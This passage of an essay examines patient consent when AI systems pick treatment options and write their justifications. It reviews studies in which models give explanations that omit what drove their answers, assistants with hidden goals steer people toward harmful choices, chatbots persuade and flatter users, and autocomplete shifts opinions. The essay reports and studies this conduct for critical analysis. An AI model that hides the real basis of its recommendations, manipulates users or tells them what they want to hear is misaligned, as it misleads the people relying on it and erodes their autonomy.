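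Yan also limited the participants' rules to one of three answers for each of four broad categories. Someone who wanted to allow only purchases under $20, or messages to her sister but nobody else, could not write that rule. Yan suggests that narrower rules might help people commit in advance, and that a system could propose such rules based on a user's earlier approvals. The system would then be choosing which rules the user considers.

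## If a system chose the options, did the person take part in the decision?

When Ruth Adler ticked the knee replacement, she showed that she thought it was at least as good as either the injections or refusing both. She didn't show that it was the best of the twelve plans, because she never saw ten of them. How much this matters depends on who picked the two she saw and what they were trying to achieve.

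Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built a simple model of this kind of power with local referendums on public spending in mind. It is now known as the setter model. The setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. If the budget fails, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance. Residents can't hold out for the budget they would like best, because nobody else can propose it. By contrast, when candidates compete for votes, economists usually expect spending to end up where the median voter wants it.

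### One patient, one offer

Suppose treatment intensity runs from 0 to 100. A patient's ideal is 40, and the further a treatment is from 40, the less she likes it. The hospital's managers set the options, and they would like her to have 90, perhaps because intensive treatment pays better. They make her one offer, and if she refuses it, she stays at 10.

She accepts an offer $x$ if it is at least as close to her ideal as the fallback is:

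$$|x - 40| \le |10 - 40| = 30$$

So she accepts anything from 10 to 70. (*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) uses much the same distance rule for a single person with a veto.) The managers offer 70, the highest intensity she will take. She says yes and ends up 30 points from her ideal, as far away as if she had refused. Romer and Rosenthal assume that people vote yes when they are indifferent. Without that assumption, the managers can offer 69.

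If refusal left her at 30 instead, she would accept only offers from 30 to 50, and the managers would offer 50. In general, if her ideal is $m$ and the fallback $q$ is below it, the best offer for the managers is $2m - q$, as long as this is no more than they want. Raising the fallback by one point therefore lowers the offer by one point. Once the fallback reaches her ideal of 40, she will reject anything higher.

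A bad default helps whoever makes the offer. Romer and Rosenthal write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one, even if they would all prefer a smaller project. Romer and Rosenthal also conclude that most voters may be better off if the official can impose some tax without asking them. If every dollar needs approval, a no vote means no service, and people will approve a lot of spending to avoid that.

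The same applies to consent. A patient who gets basic care at 30 if she refuses ends up with 50, while one who gets only 10 if she refuses ends up with 70. A hospital that wants patients' approval to mean more should look at what happens to those who refuse. Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the setter can't change the fallback. Ruth's hospital probably can, for example by deciding whether a patient who refuses keeps her place in the queue.

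The patient in the example seems to have taken part in deciding between 70 and 10, but not in deciding which treatment to offer as the alternative to 10. Her judgement affected the result only by limiting what the managers could get her to accept. She could have refused, and if her ideal had been 35, they would have offered only 60. Her informed consent to 70 may still be valid even though she didn't help choose the options, since on Faden and Beauchamp's account it doesn't matter who came up with a proposal.

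### Giving the patient more power

Suppose the patient can add an option that the hospital must honour. She adds 40 and chooses it. If adding an option requires something she would give up 5 points to avoid, such as another appointment, she will accept 45 instead, and the managers will offer 45. So the power to add an option can help her even if she never uses it, provided the managers know she has it.

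In the model, seeing the discarded options doesn't help the patient, because she already knows she would prefer 40 and still can't choose it. But real patients often don't know what exists, and a list may show them what to ask for or where else to go. Suppose the patient learns from the list that another hospital offers 40, and that the burden of travelling there is equivalent to 15 points. Refusing now leaves her 15 points from her ideal instead of 30, so the highest number the managers can get her to accept falls to 55.

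A second proposer helps if its aims differ from the managers'. Suppose the patient can pick whichever of two offers is closer to her ideal.

- If the second proposer wants 20, each side has to move towards 40 to beat the other, and she ends up with 40.
- If it wants 60, it offers 60. The managers could beat this only with an offer they like even less, so she gets 60.
- If it also wants 90, neither side gains by undercutting the other, and both may offer 70.

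A second AI system with the same target as the first may therefore add an opinion without adding competition, unless each system also gains from being the one the person picks. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would remove all or only some of the setter's power.

The patient may also be able to refuse and wait for a better offer. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) describes the intuition, taken from work on price bargaining, that a person with a veto compares the current proposal with the revisions she expects, not with the fallback. If our patient expects an offer of 50 after refusing 70, she will refuse 70. In groups, repeated proposals can instead favour the setter. In the legislative model in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the setter gets her favourite outcome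 whatever the initial default.

A yes therefore shows that the person thought the option was at least as good as what they expected to happen if they refused. If Ruth wrongly believes that the hospital will never make another offer, her yes shows even less about how much she likes the replacement.

### What the model assumes

Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. It assumes that the setter has no rival and makes only one proposal, and that everyone knows what each option would bring. Most importantly for this case, it assumes that the setter knows the voters' preferences.

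The last assumption matters because a patient can end up closer to her ideal when the managers don't know what it is. Suppose they think 40 and 30 are equally likely. With an ideal of 30, she would accept nothing above 50. If the managers offer 70, she accepts half the time, and the average intensity is 40 (half of 70 plus half of 10). If they offer 50, she always accepts. So they offer 50, and a patient whose ideal is 40 ends up 10 points away from it instead of 30 points away.

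*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who faces a possible veto and may offer a menu instead of a single option. If a veto is likely enough, the proposer can do best by offering the full range of options and letting the other person choose. A wide menu is therefore weak evidence of concern for the patient, because self-interest could also explain it.

AI systems can weaken this protection by learning about the patient first. If Ruth tells the tablet how much pain and how long a recovery she could tolerate, the system can use her answers to find either the plan closest to her ideal or the most intensive plan she would still accept. The conversation would look the same to her in both cases, so a hospital can't show that its system serves patients just by pointing out that it asks them what they want.

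Assuming that everyone knows what the options would bring also leaves out the effect of the supplied reasons. A real patient learns about her options partly from the text beside them. Suppose the text convinces her that refusal would leave her at 0, when it would leave her at 10. She will then accept an offer of 80, which is 40 points from her ideal and worse than refusing. Selective but true evidence might produce the same mistake. Her approval reflects how the options seemed to her, so it is only as reliable as her beliefs about them.

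### Adequate options

The setter model measures how much a person loses when somebody else picks the options, but not how many options she is owed. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argues that a person is autonomous only if she has an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to choose, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man trapped in a pit who has enough food and can decide when to eat and sleep, but can't decide anything that matters. Raz also imagines a woman on an island where a fierce animal hunts her. Everything she decides matters enormously, but she can think only about staying alive.

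Raz thinks variety matters more than the number of options. Someone choosing among hundreds of identical houses has less of a choice than someone choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. So a hospital can't give Ruth, the patient in our example, an adequate range by offering her 68, 69 and 70. Three quite different options, such as an operation, injections and supervised exercise, might well be adequate for her even if nine more exist.

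Raz's condition is about a whole life, however, so applying it to a decision about one tablet stretches it somewhat. Ruth may lead an autonomous life even though she made one decision from a poor list. The condition also allows a range of options to be adequate without the person's favourite, so a system could satisfy it and still leave out what Ruth would have chosen. It seems more useful as a minimum. If the only alternative to an operation is severe pain, Ruth is a bit like the hunted woman, and more detail about the operation won't change that.

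A good adviser has to narrow the options. A doctor who handed Ruth twelve plans and a stack of journal articles would do little to respect her autonomy. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma here. If people face every available option alone, the complexity may overwhelm them and they lose the ability to act effectively. If automated systems narrow the options for them, their priorities increasingly come from outside, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

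Koralus thinks Cass Sunstein is too quick to dismiss general objections to choice architecture. As Koralus reports it, Sunstein argues that such objections are pointless because every choice comes in some frame, with some default. But a frame can exist without anyone designing it, just as many old cities have streets that nobody planned. Ruth may inevitably see some list, but it doesn't have to be one that somebody designed to make her choose the replacement.

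Sunstein's argument also concerns nudges, which change what people do without changing what is objectively available to them. For example, an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default still lets them leave. A system that drops exercise from Ruth's list does something stronger than a nudge because, although she could in theory have asked for exercise, she had no reason to.

### When is it legitimate to narrow the options?

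If narrowing the options is unavoidable, some ways of doing it must be acceptable. A natural requirement is that the person can find out the criteria. Sunstein himself says that officials owe citizens transparency. For Ruth, a sentence such as "We show the two plans with the shortest hospital stays" would meet this requirement.

The criteria should also serve the person's own aims. A system that removes every plan with a six-month recovery because Ruth has to look after her husband does what a good adviser would do. But this can't be an absolute requirement, because hospitals have other patients. If there is one physiotherapist for two hundred people, the hospital may fairly reserve exercise for those who would benefit most. It shouldn't, however, present a limit on its own resources as a judgement about what suits Ruth.

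Ruth should also be able to reopen the list easily before she does anything she can't undo. In the setter model, this is the power to add an option, and it limits the managers to offers she wouldn't bother to replace. It matters more for a knee replacement, which is permanent, than for a trial of painkillers. It also depends on her knowing the criteria, since a patient who doesn't know that cost determined her list has little reason to reopen it.

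These conditions can partly compensate for each other. A friend who recommends two restaurants needn't explain his criteria, because we can easily look for a third. If a hospital can't let Ruth reopen the list, say because the surgical team needs an answer tonight, it matters more that the criteria were hers.

### Do the stated reasons explain the selection?

A hospital could publish criteria that had nothing to do with how its system ranked the plans. Suppose the system ranked Ruth's plans by which beds were free, put the replacement first because the surgical ward had space, and then wrote a paragraph about stairs and pain. Even if every sentence in that paragraph were true, Ruth would be misinformed, because putting it under the recommendation implies that those facts are why the system recommended the replacement, and they aren't.

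Even if the operation is good for Ruth and she knows the facts in its favour, she has lost some evidence and the chance to respond to the actual basis for the ranking. She probably took the recommendation as a sign that the replacement ranked above eleven other plans on medical grounds, which would be a further reason to choose it beyond anything in the paragraph. A ranking by free beds gives her no such reason. If she points out that her building has a lift, the ranking won't change, because it never depended on the stairs. If she had known about the beds, she could have asked what the system would recommend in March.

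The hospital could fix this without changing the ranking by writing "We can offer this soonest, because the surgical ward has space" and then listing the medical points for and against. The explanation would be accurate, but even so, Ruth might reasonably think that free beds are a poor basis for choosing an operation.

Patients would probably not spot the mismatch themselves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score is the share of the books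 they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

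Moving sponsored books up the list had little effect, but having the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them. The chatbot's arguments were about the books, but a random draw determined which books it argued for. The labels didn't significantly reduce the effect, which is evidence against the idea that disclosing a criterion is enough. Giving people a way to act on the information may help more.

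The stakes were low, though. Because the draw was random, a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. When Salvi and colleagues told people which books were sponsored and let them swap their book for a dollar, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. People could also consider the books that weren't sponsored, whereas Ruth couldn't consider the plans the system removed.

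### Measuring whether explanations are faithful

Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it matches what led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that a model's internal reasoning is difficult to examine directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in its behaviour. They change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

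Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had influenced the answer, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which repeated the experiment on other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

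Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints claiming that they had given that answer before (35.5%).

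DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double its earlier score. To explain the increase, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and he counted acknowledgements more generously. Scoring the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%, so none of these numbers can be treated as the single rate at which models explain themselves honestly.

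Another comparison matters more for Ruth, because patients usually see the final answer and not the reasoning behind it. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in the final answer in only about 28.6%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but it could also happen because final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

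In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. A hint like "the correct answer is option B" is unusually blunt, but a hospital system could easily contain something similar, such as a field that names the preferred plan.

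Another study design tests the reasons a model gives by removing them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%).

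Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The test can't really show that, because reasons overlap. If Ruth's scan and her symptoms would each justify a replacement, deleting only one won't change the answer, even if the system used both. Easy questions probably contain more overlapping clues, which might also explain why correct answers were harder to change. Deleting several concepts together would be a better test.

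The experiments closest to Ruth's selection stage test for factors that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its explanations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using pairs of applications that differed in one respect. One loan test changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair with identical finances, the stated reason for rejecting one applicant was his debts, and the stated reason for approving the other was that his creditworthiness outweighed his debts. An applicant could not learn from either explanation what had made the difference, even if every figure in it were true.

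These effects were small, usually around three to five percentage points, so most of the reasoning about debts and income may have been a fair account of most decisions. We also can't use the method to estimate how often explanations leave out something important, because it specifically searches for omissions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make a similar complaint about earlier tests and ask instead whether explanations are informative. If a model explains why it thinks a patient has heart disease, someone who reads the explanation should be better at predicting what it will say about a slightly different patient. They tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs, with other models making the predictions, and measured

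$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. If predictions were 70% correct without the explanation and 79% correct with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information that an outsider lacks.

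This is good evidence that AI explanations are informative. But they eliminated well under half of the prediction errors, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

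*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how sensible an explanation looks is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. The researchers asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would change the model's own answer about it, then checked whether the answer changed. Larger models did better, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, though Young found no clear relationship with size and Mayne and colleagues found a mixed one. When prompted to identify its key reasons before editing, a model made edits that more closely matched the evidence people had marked as important, but those edits changed its answer less often. The tasks were simple, such as judging whether a film review was positive, so it isn't clear how far these results apply to medical advice.

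All of these experiments test a model that explains its own answer. Ruth's hospital might instead use one program to rank the plans and a language model to write about the winner. If the language model receives her file and the name of the winning plan, but not the basis for the ranking, it can't report that basis, however faithful it is in other tests. The hospital would have to log the ranking and pass the log to the language model. The hospital could then run Ruth's file again with the surgical ward marked as full. If the replacement drops to fourth place, the paragraph about stairs didn't explain why it came first.

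## Whose reasons are they once the person has adopted them?

That evening, Ruth Adler's daughter asks why she chose the operation. Ruth says that it gives her the best chance of climbing her stairs without pain. She believes this and can talk at length about the third floor. But the system wrote that sentence, and before reading it Ruth had mostly been thinking about the anaesthetic. It may not matter much who wrote the reason first if it has since become hers, but if it hasn't, her daughter has learned more about the system's output than about Ruth's own thinking.

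Ruth's sincerity doesn't settle the question, because people can also be sincere when they defend choices they never made.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked for reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident justifications for choices they hadn't made. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. The effect is weaker but still occurs when people care about the question. In 2012, Hall and colleagues reversed people's answers to moral and political questions. People noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some defended the position they had rejected.

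A swap can also have lasting effects. Wu describes later experiments in which swapped faces influenced people's subsequent choices and reversed political answers shifted their voting intentions. A person may therefore come to act on a reason she invented to explain a mistake.

Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people judge AI-written text. Fifty people from the recruitment site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses, much as paid annotators do when developers train a language model on human preferences. After half of the pairs, the next page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response the person had turned down.

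Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But the justifications as a whole are more mixed than this example suggests:

| What the participant wrote about | Swaps |
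|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 |
| Described the response they had actually chosen | 69 |
| Described the swapped response | 42 |
| Wrote something too vague to match to either | 71 |

People clearly took their reasons from the wrong text in only 21% of cases. In another 34.5%, they described something that wasn't on the page, so they had kept their original reasons even though they didn't object.

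Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. Eleven objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so 40% showed some awareness. Those who noticed but didn't object may have assumed that the website had a bug, or may not have wanted to make a fuss. Either way, the record would wrongly show them preferring a response they had rejected.

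Swaps were easy to miss in the experiment because the text was unfamiliar, participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their justifications, and nothing important depended on their answers. Participants also agreed with earlier annotators' choices only 56.1% of the time, so many pairs were probably hard to choose between. Language models did most of the coding of the justifications, with some manual checks.

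Ruth would certainly notice if the hospital booked her for injections instead of an operation. She might not notice if her file gave the wrong reason for the right operation. Wu swapped people's options and let them supply the reasons, so we can't tell from this experiment how often people would accept someone else's reason for a choice they did make. In a hospital that drafts its records automatically, that seems like the likelier mistake. (It also suggests some caution about using written justifications to test whether patients understood.)

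### How far do AI-written arguments move people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

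| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

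The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the elite debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of what they heard that was inaccurate.

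It is hard to say which reason a persuaded person has adopted. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether a long list of claims helps persuade people because each claim adds a little, because the list is more likely to include one that suits a particular person, or because people take its length as a sign of a strong case. If Ruth read 37 points and the one about stairs struck her as important, she found a reason she can use. If she was mainly impressed by the number of points, her reason is something like "there's a lot to be said for it", even if she remembers the stairs as an example.

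In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

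Ruth's approval takes effect while the arguments are fresh, and she will still have the new knee after they fade. That gives a hospital some cause to ask patients again before an irreversible operation, although the study didn't test whether a gap of days or weeks would make a difference. The fading doesn't prove that the reasons were never Ruth's, since people also forget reasons they came up with themselves.

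The participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers, so the results may not carry over to a patient and a hospital she knows. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, which Ruth's hospital may not have done. But an AI system can influence people without a long conversation. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI-written summary among their search results reported attitudes closer to its stance than people who saw none. Ruth's paragraph is more like one of these summaries than a debate.

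### Do people notice?

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine, and didn't ask them to guess. Other experiments have looked more directly at what people notice.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant was meant to help, another had a hidden goal of steering participants towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

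In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful assistant, 42.3% with the assistant that had a hidden goal, and 41.5% with the one that also had tactics. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with either assistant that had the hidden goal, compared with 28.3% or 35.8% with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). The hidden goal alone was enough to raise the switching rate, and the tactics added little.

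Between 76% and 87% of participants still described the steering assistants as helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the version without tactics and 28.9% in the version with them. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% did so for either version. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious. Participants were choosing for an imaginary user among products with no brand names, which probably made them easier to steer. Someone spending her own money has plans and habits that may lead her to resist.

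A person's own reasons are even harder to separate from supplied ones when she writes them down herself. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, while others used a tool that suggested phrases in favour of testing. Those who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale. Views shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing, which had a smaller effect.

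In the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks in advance, used four other political topics, and told some participants about the tool's bias before or after they wrote. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. Most people who saw the biased suggestions found them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the tool had influenced them.

The experiments measured only short-term effects on political opinions and don't show why writing with the tool has a stronger effect than reading. Still, the results should worry a hospital that replaces the tick box with "Tell us in your own words why you chose this" and adds autocomplete to save patients time. Ruth's file would then contain a paragraph she typed herself, but it might show less about what she thinks than the tick did.

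Warnings haven't worked much better against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A label warning that it might validate them "even when you are wrong" lowered their trust in it, but didn't reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

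*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) also found that recognising a model's bias didn't protect people from it. Knowing more about AI in general seemed to help in some comparisons, but the samples were small. Like the "Sponsored" labels on e-books, these warnings seem to change people's opinion of the source more than their opinion on the question. So a patient may honestly say she was sceptical of the tablet's advice, even though her view moved most of the way towards it.

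### When the system agrees with the patient

Sycophancy also creates a different problem, in which the person brings the conclusion and the system supplies the reasons. In another part of his study, Wu had language models choose between two responses, then told them that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model of the 13 switched its choice 91.4% of the time. If Ruth already wants injections and says so, a system like this may well write her an excellent case for them.

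Ruth would recognise that case as her own view, and in a way she would be right. But the system would have done her rationalizing for her, and nothing in the conversation would have tested whether she should want injections. A hospital that has shown that a reason is the person's own therefore still needs to show that it is a good one.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million real conversations with the assistant Claude for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in personal areas such as relationships. In some, the assistant wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with a greater risk of distortion.

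The study measured potential, so it doesn't show how many people were actually worse off or whether they would have written something similar themselves. The ratings still matter for Ruth's hospital, because if it judges its system by patient satisfaction, it may end up rewarding the conversations in which patients did the least thinking.

### What makes a reason one's own?

Philosophers have mostly asked what makes a desire or a decision a person's own, but their answers also apply to reasons. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also wish that he didn't want it. On this approach, the stairs are Ruth's own reason if she thinks it over and wants that consideration to move her, even though she first read it on a tablet.

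Graff's *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) gives a standard objection that all of a person's attitudes, including those she uses to judge the others, might result from manipulation or oppressive socialisation. In a well-known example, a wife willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because of how she was brought up. Choice blindness adds a practical difficulty. If people can produce reasons on the spot for a choice they didn't make, Ruth's "yes, I stand by that" is easy to obtain. A defender of Frankfurt could fairly reply that real reflection takes more than answering a question on a screen. But then a hospital that has only Ruth's on-screen answer doesn't know whether she has reflected.

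Gerald Dworkin added a condition about history. In a phrase that Graff quotes, autonomy is "authenticity plus procedural independence", so a person must identify with what moves her and have come to do so in an acceptable way. John Christman's version, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), asks roughly whether she would have resisted developing a desire if she had paid attention to the process. The hospital could try something like this with Ruth by telling her that the replacement came first because of free beds, not her stairs. The reason passes if she says the stairs matter to her anyway, but not if she says she'd like to think again.

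The e-book experiment came close to testing this. Most people kept their sponsored book after learning about the sponsorship, which Christman could take as some evidence that the choice was theirs. But by then the chatbot had already shaped how they saw the book, so it would be better to tell people how the recommendation came about before they read the arguments.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a more extreme case. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth doesn't share those values until brainwashers secretly give them to her overnight. The two now have much the same values, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous in acting on them, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

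Ruth's paragraph looks nothing like brainwashing, because she can judge it for herself and doubt or ignore it. Mele's account therefore gives her little ground for disowning the stairs as her reason merely because software suggested them. The autocomplete experiments are harder to settle on his account, since people moved towards the view the tool's suggestions favoured even when they turned down every phrase it offered. They may have thought about the suggestions and found them convincing. If they didn't, the tool came closer to bypassing their judgement, though on a much smaller scale than in Beth's brainwashing.

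Graff argues that autonomy requires a person to be able to act for reasons that really favour what she does, and her decisions to fit her wider commitments and plans. In his example, Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. A social media site shows her photos of her friends at parties until she feels insecure, then advertises a concert, and she buys tickets. She may well have a good reason to go, but it has little to do with anything she has decided to pursue.

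If Ruth's building has a lift, the paragraph about stairs fails the first condition. If it doesn't, the answer depends on her other plans. Suppose she has promised to look after her grandson all summer, a promise she would break if she spent months recovering. The stairs are still a good reason, but the tablet has made them more prominent than her own plans would. Suppose instead that she has been saving for a walking holiday. The paragraph then fits what she was already trying to do, even if she had never thought about her knee in those terms.

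This test has the advantage that other people can check it against what Ruth said and did before the system wrote anything. But Graff is concerned with repeated influence over many evenings rather than a single decision. He also allows that people may change their plans, so a poor fit could just mean Ruth has changed her mind. A system can also imitate a good fit by writing about the walking holiday mentioned in Ruth's file, even if the ranking depended on something else.

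Graff thinks we can criticise a company without proving that a particular person lost her autonomy. Exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if we can't say which of them will fall ill, and he thinks that predictably and avoidably putting people's autonomy at risk is wrong in a similar way. This reasoning fits the hospital's situation, since the hospital can't know what each patient would have thought without the paragraph but can find out whether its text leads patients in general to act on reasons unconnected to their plans.

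### Who has to answer for the reason?

*Unowned Reasons*, a thesis on AI in government and other public institutions, judges ownership by an external test, which it calls answerability. This test is met when an identifiable person has to defend, revise or withdraw the reasons behind a binding decision. Even an accurate AI-written rationale fails it if the rationale enters the decision and nobody has to answer for it. The thesis uses the term "answerability theater" for cases where the signatures and procedures are in place but nobody can defend the reasons.

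This standard doesn't suit Ruth very well. She can refuse without a good reason, so a hospital that made her defend her choice would be treating consent as a test of her reasoning. The standard suits Dr Lund much better, although extending it from public institutions to a surgeon is a further step. If a colleague asks him why the hospital didn't offer Ruth exercise, and he can only read the paragraph about stairs aloud, his countersignature is just for show. He would need to know why the system dropped exercise, or be able to find out, and have the authority to put it back.

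Being answerable for a claim is also different from endorsing it. A barrister can answer for an argument she doesn't believe, and Ruth can wholeheartedly believe something without having a duty to defend it.

The accounts can therefore disagree about a single case. Suppose Ruth learns about the free beds but still endorses the reason about the stairs, even though the operation means breaking her promise to her grandson. Suppose also that Dr Lund can't explain the ranking. The reason is Ruth's on Frankfurt's view and probably on Christman's. Graff would have more doubts, because the reason conflicts with Ruth's commitments. On the answerability account, the hospital has countersigned a recommendation that nobody there can defend.

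For Ruth's consent, Christman's question seems the most useful, because it depends on facts that the hospital has and she can't discover alone. It also leaves the decision with her, whereas a coherence test might tempt the hospital to overrule a patient whose choice seems out of character. For Dr Lund's review, answerability matters more, because he could be sincere about the stairs without having checked anything.

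### Most reasons come from other people

This standard may seem impossible to meet. If a reason can't be ours when it comes from someone else, we have hardly any reasons of our own. Ruth knows that cartilage wears out, that operations can cause infections, and even what day she was born, only because other people told her.

The objection defeats any view on which the source alone disqualifies a reason, but none of these accounts is such a view. We still need to know when it is acceptable to rely on someone else's word. Philosophers have argued about this most in discussing moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim on someone else's authority without seeing why it is true.

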